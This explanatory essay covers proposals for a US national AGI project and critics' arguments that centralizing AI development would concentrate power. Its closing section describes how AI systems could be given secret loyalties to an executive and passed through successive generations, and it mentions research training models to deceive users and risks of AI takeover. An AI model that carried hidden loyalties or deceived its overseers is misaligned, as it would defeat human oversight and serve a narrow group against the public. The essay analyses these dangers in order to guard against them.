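# The case against a US national AGI project as a concentration of power

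## The proposals for a US national AGI project

A US national AGI project is a proposed effort, led or controlled by the federal government, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually by pooling the staff and computing power of the leading AI companies. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds capable humans at essentially all cognitive work. The idea gained wide attention in 2024 through an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June and a recommendation that a federal commission on China sent to Congress in November. Aschenbrenner and the commissioners wanted the United States to reach AGI before China does, and to keep it in the hands of a democracy. Some AI safety researchers replied that the project could produce a concentration of power at home, meaning a shift of control over decisions and resources to so few people that others can no longer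 check them.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive work. Advocates of a national project expect it to follow soon after AGI, and they mean superintelligence when they talk about weapons. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so a single theft could give a rival everything that an expensive training run produced.

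Government control over AI development comes in degrees. Under the loosest arrangement, the Pentagon buys AI through defense contracts, much as it buys aircraft, and the companies keep competing. Under soft nationalization, the government increases its control through contracts, reporting duties, security rules and threats, but does not take over the companies. Under a tighter arrangement, the companies might merge their AGI work into a joint venture that answers to the government, while private shareholders keep their stakes. Under full nationalization, the government owns or directly operates the companies or their AI work.

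Centralization, which is separate from ownership, means that only one project in the US and its allies trains the most advanced models from scratch. A government could own three laboratories and let them compete, which would be nationalization without centralization. It could also centralize development by pushing private companies into one consortium without buying a share in any of them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) deals with the most extreme case, a single project under direct government control, and says that existing law might already allow it. Under the Defense Production Act, the executive branch can compel companies to accept contracts that it considers necessary for national defense.

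### Aschenbrenner's forecast and proposal

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his own account, reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He then launched an investment fund for AGI alongside a 165-page essay, "Situational Awareness". The fund gave him a financial interest in the future he was forecasting, though that doesn't affect whether the forecast is right.

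Aschenbrenner (2024) based his forecast on trends in AI progress. He estimated that in the four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, AI went from roughly the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-school student. The computing power used in training roughly tripled each year. If these trends held for a few more years, they would bring another jump of similar size, and he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected progress to speed up sharply after that, because companies could set vast numbers of AGI systems to work on AI research and get a decade of advances in a year. He expected this "intelligence explosion", as he and others call it, in 2028 or 2029, with superintelligence by 2030. In the journal Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) objected that the claim of imminence rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

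*Situational Awareness* covers the government's role in its chapter *IV. The Project*, where Aschenbrenner argues that no startup can handle superintelligence. He starts with its military effects. He expects superintelligence to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and says a lead of a few months could be decisive in a conflict. He thinks that once officials see this, they will treat AGI as a defense project, whoever nominally owns it.

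His most concrete argument is about theft. He doubts that any private company could protect its model weights if stealing them became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. Protection would take extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring, work inside secure government facilities and physical defense of the data centers, and only the state can supply some of these. He holds that security alone makes a government project necessary. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the measures he lists require close government involvement at each site that holds dangerous weights, but they don't require that there be only one such site or that the government direct the research done there.

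The safety argument is that commercial competition could push every company to race through the intelligence explosion, when it might be more prudent to give up some of the lead over China to solve safety problems first. Aschenbrenner imagines officials having to balance ambiguous test results against intelligence about stolen weights as they decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He thinks regulation cannot cope with such decisions, though he allows that it may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. The safety argument therefore depends on his forecast of rapid progress in a way that the argument about theft does not.

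He adds that private executives should not command what would amount to the most powerful weapon in the world, and that only the existing government chain of command has a record of managing such a weapon. He also wants a government strong enough to organize the rest of the world. An inner alliance would include Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, modeled on the secret wartime pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' nuclear work. A broader group of states would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for not building their own.

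Aschenbrenner says the project might be literal nationalization but need not be. He thinks it more likely that the Defense Department would deal with the AI companies roughly as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or that the cloud providers, the AI companies and the government would form a joint venture. The companies would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He notes in a footnote that this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since the government never lets the companies that make parts for nuclear weapons possess a finished one. Private companies would develop civilian uses later, as Boeing developed the 707 airliner from its work on bombers.

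On the range set out earlier, then, his main version stops short of state ownership but goes all the way to centralization.

He insists that his main claim is a prediction. He writes that there will be some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 "whether we like it or not", and he expects it to come about much as the US response to Covid did. In February 2020 officials were still downplaying the threat, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects alarming demonstrations, such as AI that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies, to change minds in Washington just as abruptly. The pandemic is decent evidence that the US government can spend enormous sums quickly, but weaker evidence for a merger, because the government left vaccine development to competing companies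 and paid them under contract.

Another reason to doubt the prediction is that it is unclear what sort of thing AGI will be. If it resembles a single weapon, a government has strong reason to keep it from everyone else. If it is closer to a general input that thousands of businesses combine with their own tools and data, a government could keep its military applications secret without controlling the companies that supply the input, as armies already do with computer chips.

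The chapter also makes many recommendations. Aschenbrenner calls the project the only sane option. He argues that if it is coming anyway, it should come early, to leave time for security work and for assembling a functioning laboratory. He suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. His prediction that the project will happen and his recommendation of it support each other, so it helps to assess them separately. If the project is inevitable, opposing it is a waste of effort and only its design is left to discuss. Otherwise the recommendation needs its own justification, which is mostly that government is bad at this and startups are worse. He expects the government to be late and clumsy, and says he is not confident that it would handle the safety problems competently. He gives little space to intermediate arrangements, such as several companies working under government security and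 binding rules. He says that how the checks and balances would work is an open problem that hardly anyone has studied.

### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report every year on how trade with China affects national security. The commission can only advise. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, published on November 19, 2024, contains 32 recommendations, and all twelve commissioners voted for it. The first of the ten recommendations they considered most significant is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

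Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items in the AI ecosystem. DX is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the government uses to have its orders filled first. A chipmaker must fill a DX-rated order before lower-rated and ordinary commercial orders. Depending on who received the rated orders, this could become a powerful way to influence competition, since AI companies outside the program would have to wait for chips while those inside it were served first.

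The recommendation omits nearly everything that bears on the concentration of power. It does not specify which agency would run the program, how much money it would get, whether one company or several would hold the contracts, who would control the finished model, who could use it, or how Congress would supervise the program. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, acknowledged the gap when Axios (2025) interviewed him in February. He said that, like the Manhattan and Apollo projects, the work would have to run through contracts, in this case with AI companies, and added that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said there were risks along the way, but he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one.

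The commission's proposal is therefore much less definite than Aschenbrenner's. Contracts with four or five rival companies would satisfy its text, and so would a forced merger. The President and the President's appointees in the executive branch would choose between them. Readers on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety field discusses its work, noticed this within days. In *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a discussion thread there, one commenter first took the contracting clause as a path to soft nationalization, with government money becoming a large part of the leading companies' revenue. On reflection, the commenter thought it quite possible that the executive would instead pick a single company for political reasons, pay it a great deal under a vague contract and hardly supervise it. Another reader searched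 the commission's full report for any mention of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and found none.

### The evidence that China is racing

A proposal to race to AGI assumes that a rival is racing too. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters when the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI". In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence and found that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, each time in the passages that recommend building it.

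The chapter behind the recommendation, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), supports him in its key findings. The commission judged that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that it and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips. It described China's success across the main aspects of AI competition as "mixed". It also documented heavy Chinese investment, military applications and a long-standing wish to lead the world in technology. These findings are equally compatible with a crash program to build AGI and with an ordinary, if aggressive, industrial policy.

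Lovely argues for the second reading. China's 2017 national AI plan is the usual source for the claim that Beijing means to dominate AI by 2030. Its target for the size of the country's AI industry was one trillion yuan, which he puts at about $190 billion. He cites a commercial forecast that the American market alone will reach $224 billion by then. China's target looks to him like an ambition for a growing industry, far short of the economic upheaval that forecasters associate with AGI. He also compares Helberg's claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defense officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

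The parallel is imperfect, because the missile gap was a false claim about what the Soviets had, while the commission acknowledged that the United States was ahead in AI, and the dispute is over what China intends. A plan from 2017 is also weak evidence of intentions in late 2024, after ChatGPT had changed nearly everyone's view of the technology. Lovely does not assert that China is not racing, only that the commission would presumably have printed solid evidence if it had any. This inference is fair but not conclusive, because the commission receives classified briefings and puts some of what it learns in a classified annex.

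Some of his other complaints matter less. The report refers to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI as a model when it is a company. These errors are embarrassing, but they have no bearing on China's intentions. The definition of AGI is a more serious problem. In the same sentence, the commission describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first is roughly what most people in the field mean by AGI, and the second is close to superintelligence. Programs to "acquire" one or the other would have different costs, dangers and end points, and Congress could not tell from the text which it was paying for.

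Kuiken came closest to answering the criticism in the Axios interview, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled Washington with its models. He said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. This precaution has some merit, because DeepSeek showed that Chinese developers were closer than many Americans had supposed, and a country that waits for proof of a rival's secret program may get it too late. But it is an argument for acting without evidence, and it would justify the same program whatever China was doing. It also depends on the program being harmless if China turns out not to have been racing. The program would do harm if announcing an American race persuaded Beijing to start one, or if it damaged American institutions.

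### What became of the recommendation

The commission has not publicly renewed its proposal as a leading priority. The USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) again highlights ten recommendations, among them a single agency for export controls and sanctions, a goal of leadership in quantum computing by 2030, and a rule letting Chinese customers rent the most advanced American chips through the cloud but not buy them. None of those printed in full calls for an AGI program. One of the ten is classified, and the public text gives only its subject, "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", so it may or may not propose a revised AGI program.

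The commission did not disown the idea either. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff working paper from March, still gives the 2024 definition of AGI, but its main concern is that China could use data from its factories to build an advantage in AI even if American controls on advanced chips succeed. By August, Kuiken, then the commission's vice chair, had shifted his emphasis in the same direction. 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Reuters story, quotes him calling a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation.

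The commission's newest report, USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on November 18, 2026. It has one chapter on how China turns data into an asset and another on China's bid to control the whole chain of AI technology, from chips to model weights. Radio Free Asia's summary of the 30 recommendations, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), highlights independent security assessments for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, a requirement that exporters certify that sales of advanced AI chips to China will not crowd out American needs, and an "American data initiative". The summary does not mention an AGI program. The 2024 proposal seems to have continued mainly as a phrase used by people outside the commission.

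### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials set up an advisory committee that did little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. General Leslie Groves ran it for the Army, and J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs. The United States dropped two of them on Japan in August 1945.

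The new proposals borrow selectively from the Manhattan Project. According to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, the calls for a second project all involve central direction by the state and the mobilization of public and private talent. Aschenbrenner also adopts the original's secure site and wartime urgency, but suggests that the new project should not be concealed from Congress as the old one was. Kuiken favors the original's contracts with industry. Energy Secretary Chris Wright also made the comparison, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and the White House has linked its Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project.

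The clearest difference from the Manhattan Project is that private companies are already doing the work. Daniel Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are all private, and that companies are mobilizing huge sums without any government telling them to. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* notes that the Manhattan Project cost around $30 billion in today's money, while investors in Stargate, a single private data center venture, have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. One usual reason for a government crash program, that nobody else will pay, is therefore largely absent. A centralized AGI project would also affect the distribution of power differently, because it would have to absorb or shut out several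 rich organizations that already compete with each other, whereas the Army had no American bomb companies to displace in 1942.

Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, criticizes such analogies more generally, arguing that people reach for history when they are uncertain and tend to pick stories with a reassuring end that they need not spell out. In the nuclear case, the end is that the superpowers managed the arms race and the West won the Cold War. The wartime project did give the United States the bomb first, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. That precedent counts against expecting a national AGI project to secure a lasting lead.

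Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear comparison is misdirecting AI policy, but she finds it useful for showing the danger of leaving so much to one person's judgment. The President alone can order the launch of American nuclear weapons, and the heads of the leading AI companies each decide when to release models that could eventually contribute to harm on a very large scale. Unlike a missile, which kills directly within the hour, a released model does its damage later, when other people use it for biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the President's power to strike first, and most of the public is uncomfortable with the present rule, according to polls. A national AGI project would take decisions about AI away from several company heads, who can at least undercut and expose one another,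 and could put those decisions under the same President who already holds the launch authority.

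## How safety researchers' views of a single project changed

Several influential people in AI safety thought that fewer AGI developers would be safer. They mostly wanted a smaller race, or a responsible leader, and didn't ask for a project run by the US government. Most of the 2024 and 2025 warnings against such a project came from other people. The common account that safety researchers favored a single, careful project until Washington took up the idea, and then turned against it, is partly right. The best-documented change of mind, Daniel Kokotajlo's, went partly in the opposite direction, since he had opposed nationalization and came to support it.

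### Why fewer developers once looked safer

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modeled the worry about competition mathematically as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Here *e* is "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

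If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cut also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. In equilibrium, the gain equals the loss, so *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if μ is at least *en*. Adding teams reduces the loss without changing the gain, because each team is less likely to win and its own safety level matters only if it wins. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

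The danger is greater if every team can see every other team's capability, because the leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, and so takes more risk when the second team is close behind. With the same values, the chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Extra teams make the race more dangerous except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. In that case they make it safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to come first in a large field. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 6, the formulas give a 2% chance of disaster for two teams and about 0.5% for five.

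Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge, which is much weaker than arguing for a national project. Their model counts any working AI as a success. It represents the harm of one group having the AI to itself only as enmity from the losing teams, which they propose to reduce by building trust. The model therefore leaves out what the leaders of a merged project might do with a working AI, which is the later critics' main worry.

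In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a similar idea a promise: if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. If OpenAI kept the promise, one fewer company would be competing at the most dangerous moment, without government intervention. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival deserved help, and it left the terms to case-by-case agreements. The charter also rules out uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but it doesn't address whether helping the leading project win might be one of them.

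The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat the promise. Sam Altman, the chief executive, writes there that he would much rather see power over superintelligence spread among people than held by a handful of companies, and that he expects periods in which OpenAI must work with governments and other AGI efforts before it goes further. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI would lose its independence in a merger, so one would expect it to argue this whether or not it is true.

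Rival AI companies have meanwhile cooperated without merging. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported in September that the three companies had worked together on safety for several weeks, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such work.

Some people argued for outright nationalization before June 2024. On a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members did much to build the safety field, a self-described newcomer proposed that the government ban private companies from working on sufficiently large models and hire their researchers into a new agency, so that everyone would be on the same team. An experienced member replied that the idea was not new, but that most people worried about existential risk would not want it at the moment. The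 member thought this might change as more people who understood the risk entered government. The newcomer answered that governments had more reason than companies to care about harm to the public, and that officials were unaware of the danger rather than indifferent to it. The reply was that the US government's most prominent message on AI was about keeping its lead over China, and that rival state projects might sabotage one another, as the United States and Israel have sabotaged Iran's nuclear program.

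The exchange shows that the objection about racing was familiar before Aschenbrenner published, and that an advocate of nationalization could expect to hear it. One exchange isn't enough to establish what the whole field thought.

### The responses to Aschenbrenner

Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. He responded to Aschenbrenner soon after *Situational Awareness* came out, beginning with the points he thought were right. He agreed that superintelligence looked 5 or 15 years away, not 50 or more, though he found many holes in the arguments for this. He also agreed that the technology could kill everyone, that the current developers were "fundamentally unserious" about the main risks, and that they should make secrecy and protecting their intellectual property a top priority. Kokotajlo later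 gave up this view about secrecy and intellectual property.

Bensinger disagreed with Aschenbrenner about whether anyone could control what the project would build. Aschenbrenner admitted that "muddling through" on alignment was in some sense a terrible plan, but thought it might be the only one available. Bensinger expected that such a plan would normally end with everyone dead. He thought it would require unknown scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field that had progressed slowly, and a large bureaucracy that could act on them with great precision. He also found the politics incoherent, because officials would have to understand the danger well enough to manage it and still choose to take the risk, when they could work with allies to stop everyone from building AGI.

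He proposed an international alliance to prohibit AI smarter than humans. If some governments were not yet convinced, they could first confine advanced development to a limited number of jointly monitored computing clusters, with no exceptions for any government. He said the aim was to make a shutdown possible, not to centralize AGI development. Aschenbrenner had already dismissed such treaties as fanciful because each side would have too strong an incentive to break out of them. One reader of the exchange attributed the disagreement to the two men's different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Relying entirely on a worldwide ban looks riskier than Aschenbrenner's project if that chance is around 5%, but less risky if it is around 90%.

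Bensinger's dissent was almost entirely about loss of control, and he said little about what the project's leaders would do if they kept control of their AI. Other early replies also focused on issues other than concentration of power. In *The Leopold Model*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was less confident than Aschenbrenner that the trend lines would continue, but he thought that if AI did become able to replace remote workers, Aschenbrenner's forecast of what came next was strangely slow. In July 2024 Gideon Futerman argued in *Against Aschenbrenner* that Aschenbrenner's essay helps to create the danger it describes. Drawing on the political scientist Nathan Sears, he argued that governments had failed to remove earlier threats to human survival because they treated them as matters of national defense, to be met with force and deterrence, rather than as threats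 to humanity as a whole.

When the congressional commission recommended its program that November, some effective altruists blamed themselves. One wrote that "we contributed to this", since people in the movement had mentored Aschenbrenner and developed many of the ideas he used. Another asked whether any work from the movement had argued for an arms race, because the consensus seemed to be against starting a great-power war. A third pointed out that export controls on chips were popular among AI policy specialists, and called the controls a declaration of hostility that could start a race by itself. The self-critics admitted to influencing Aschenbrenner, but none of them recalled endorsing a national project.

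Owen Cotton-Barratt, formerly of the Oxford institute that produced the racing model, compared a project that gains power over the rest of the world to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even those who want to use it for good. He argued that much of people's decency depends on living among others of roughly equal power, whose approval and cooperation they need, rather than on a fixed inner goodness. Someone who no longer needs anybody escapes those pressures, and Cotton-Barratt thinks the same holds for organizations. A project that expects to become very powerful will also attract people who want power.

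He adds a moral objection. Even if the leaders stayed benevolent, everyone else would depend on their goodwill, which he compares to being a slave with a kind master. Having several projects would ease the problem, but they might collude, and even three projects would leave a great deal of power in few hands.

Cotton-Barratt's mechanism is plausible, but he supports it more with reflection than with evidence. He says in a footnote that he arrived at it partly by questioning language models about the prominent theories. The mechanism also applies to the head of a private company that gets far enough ahead, so it is an argument against any dominant project and only indirectly against a government one. He presents the essay as deliberately one-sided. He allows that a single project might be inevitable or even the best option, and wants whoever chooses it to be keenly aware of its downsides.

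Several critical papers then appeared within about five months. In December 2024 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, tentatively concluded that merging the Western AGI projects into one would do more harm than good, chiefly because it would concentrate power. Around the turn of the year Corin Katzke and Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that an American race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They modeled the contest with China as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage an American bid to monopolize superintelligence. In April Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden described in *AI-Enabled Coups* how a small group that controlled advanced AI could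 seize power without the human supporters that earlier coups needed. Kokotajlo published his reversal the same month.

A small number of authors, most of them already critical of a national project, wrote more as one began to seem possible. Futerman had been a critic since July 2024, and Davidson and Hadshar each worked on two of these papers. Reading the papers in order can therefore give the misleading impression that the field changed its mind.

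### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. In April 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which an American company automates its own research and builds superintelligence within a few years. He described his change of mind that month in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a post for the AI Futures Project, which he leads.

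He used to think openness in AGI development was bad for humanity. If developers published their research, competitors would stay close behind, and the resulting race would be won by someone who neglected safety or used AGI aggressively to take power. He told Patel that this view was traditional in the safety community, and he described the plan that went with it. A responsible developer would keep its work secret, reach AGI first, then pause and use its lead to make the system safe before continuing. The plan was also supposed to prevent tyranny, because he thought the best way to keep bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to get it first.

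He gave this up partly because of the race and partly because of the people who would win it. He came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could whether or not the leader announced its progress, so secrecy would do little to restrain them. He also expected the Chinese government to find out anyway. He noted that the Soviet Union had found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept hidden from Congress.

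He also lost faith that the winner would pause as planned. He now expected the leading American project to carry on without any serious change of priorities, even with a lead of three or six months, partly because many people at the companies seemed to be planning exactly that. Many of them thought the remaining alignment problems were minor, while others were more worried but expected to solve things along the way. Without the pause, the old argument for secrecy fails, because the lead was valuable only as time to spend on safety.

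Third, Kokotajlo became more worried about power even in the hands of well-meaning leaders. He wrote that he "didn't take concentration of power seriously enough as a problem", and he now expected events to be chaotic enough to tempt such leaders to abuse their position. For example, they might fear being tried for earlier reckless decisions if they gave up power, and ask their AI systems how to avoid a trial. He also came to think that preventing such a concentration of power was a real alternative, so choosing the right winner was no longer the only hope.

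He had thought of openness as a single scale, but now separated knowledge about the systems from possession of them, and so did not conclude that developers should publish everything. In his view, the public should know what the newest systems could do, and outside scientists should study them and criticize the developers' safety arguments, but terrorists should not get the model weights. He told Patel that he wanted perhaps 100 to 500 alignment experts in different organizations to work on the problem together, but expected that by default about ten would work on it inside one company's most secret team.

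The post had been in his drafts for about a year. Unless he added the reversal late, he changed his mind around the spring of 2024. That was before the commission's recommendation and the papers of the following winter, so those papers are unlikely to have caused the change.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo still supported nationalization, but he was uncertain and had little hope that the government would do the right thing. He said the government lacked the expertise and the companies lacked the right incentives. He also said he had "flip flopped on this." About three years earlier he had opposed nationalization, because the companies were promising to slow down when the time came and he did not want a Manhattan Project race against China. He then lost faith in the companies and came to favor government control.

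Patel, the interviewer, was the strongest opponent of nationalization in that conversation. He predicted that safety researchers would come to regret it, because national security officials would care more about beating China than about checking how an AI reasons. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, saw little difference between an autocratic agency and an autocratic company, and thought the choice depended on who was in charge.

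Kokotajlo's position has since changed again. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, he and his colleagues recommend that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030, until 2040. In an interview recorded in July 2026 and published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he discussed how the two countries might reach such an agreement. This plan gives governments a large role, but its purpose is to delay superintelligence, whereas a national AGI project would try to build it quickly.

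### Those who still see merit in centralizing

Some of the best arguments for a single project appeared in replies to Davidson and Hadshar. One commenter compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn that holds safe and dangerous systems. The commenter argued that if a dangerous system does more harm than a safe one does good, there should be as few projects as possible, even when nobody is racing. Davidson answered that one responsible company could improve everyone's prospects, for instance by solving alignment and sharing the solution, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI systems seek power. He would rather have five projects of which two solve alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter doubted that companies would share such valuable knowledge with their competitors.

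Part of this dispute was over the meaning of "centralization". The commenter applied the term to very strict regulation of several companies, because one authority would decide who could train what. Davidson and Hadshar used it only for a single project, and favored such regulation if there were several projects. The rest was a factual disagreement over whether the good done by one careful developer can outweigh the harm done by a careless one. Davidson thought it could for the next few years, but that this might reverse once AI could design new weapons of mass destruction.

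John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expected a centralized project to slow progress greatly. Aschenbrenner would consider that a serious defect, but people who want more time to solve alignment would see it as a benefit. Another commenter thought that a single project could more easily stop and investigate a warning sign. These advantages depend on who runs the project. One alignment researcher, who had been drafting an article on the same question, stopped weighing the benefits after concluding that President Trump would appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers.

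The disagreement depends more on the estimated probability of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, than on any single argument. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and acknowledged that a higher estimate could change their conclusion. A commenter explained that concentration of power among humans is a danger only if humans keep control of the AI, so the more likely a takeover is, the less it matters which humans had been in charge.

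A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of AI takeover by a tenth but, if humans stayed in control, add two percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. For someone who puts the risk of takeover at 5%, the project lowers that risk by half a point and raises the overall risk of dictatorship by almost two points. For someone who puts it at 50%, the project lowers the risk of takeover by five points and raises the risk of dictatorship by one. The two could agree about everything else and still recommend opposite policies.

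The calculation assumes that centralizing reduces the risk of AI takeover, and the authors did not concede this. They replied that a single American project might intensify the race with China and so make takeover more likely, in which case people pessimistic about AI should oppose the project too. They also denied that rule by a human dictator is obviously better than rule by an AI, since some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. The commenter would have preferred control by almost any human group to accidentally losing control to AI.

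Davidson later moved a little toward his critics. In a follow-up exchange, apparently from the spring of 2025, he wrote that other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six. Bensinger thinks the risk of takeover is high, but he doesn't favor centralization either. He considers catastrophe the normal result of building superintelligence with present methods, and wants no project to build it.

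## How removing rival developers concentrates power

Merging the leading AI companies would replace several developers with one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson think this would concentrate power because the merged organization would have more resources than any developer has now, and almost nobody outside it could match its expertise or sell a competing system. They make this argument in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note.

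The project would almost by definition have more resources than any of its predecessors, since it would have all their chips, researchers and money. This matters because potential opponents would lose those resources. Suppose four companies each hold a quarter of the country's computing power for advanced AI. A chief executive who misused one company's share would face three rivals that together had three times as much. If the four companies merged into the project, its head would control all of that computing power.

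Rivals can also expose wrongdoing. They employ people who know how developers train the most advanced models, and they have a commercial reason to publicize a competitor's failings. Academics and officials may also want to expose wrongdoing but lack the skill. Hadshar and Davidson add that competition gives developers a reason to build AI that serves its users rather than its makers, because dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. They admit that this works only if customers can tell whom the AI serves, so it offers little protection against a bias the developer has carefully hidden.

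The last step in Hadshar and Davidson's argument is that a single project could keep its best systems to itself without losing customers to a rival. Competing companies have to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. Hadshar and Davidson argue that if AI becomes able to do most cognitive work, people without the best systems will have far less power to shape their own lives than people with them. The government could order the project to license its models to many companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. But whoever ran the project could reverse that policy, whereas a company with competitors has to sell to survive. Hadshar and Davidson also expect a single project to have closer ties to the White House than several would.

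Their best guess is that centralization is probably net bad, but they say they are very uncertain. They say they could be wrong if only a single project could protect its model weights, if regulators failed to restrain several competing companies, or if someone designed a central project with robust limits on its power. They also think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters much more than which one is chosen. Their firmest advice is for readers who are very confident that centralizing would be good: "you shouldn't be." The same uncertainty is also a reason not to be very confident that centralizing would be bad.

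### Secret loyalties and outside auditors

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes more specific dangers, including secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Like a human spy, a secretly loyal system would look for ways to advance its master's interests in any situation, whereas a backdoor makes a model misbehave only when it receives a few chosen inputs.

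Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading developer. Once AI systems do most of the research there, the executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would then design its successors to be loyal too, and eventually one would be deployed in the government or the armed forces. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but in 2025 Davidson and his co-authors considered this deception basic and easy to discover. It also took a lot of technical work, which colleagues would notice, but if AI did that work, there might be few colleagues left to notice it.

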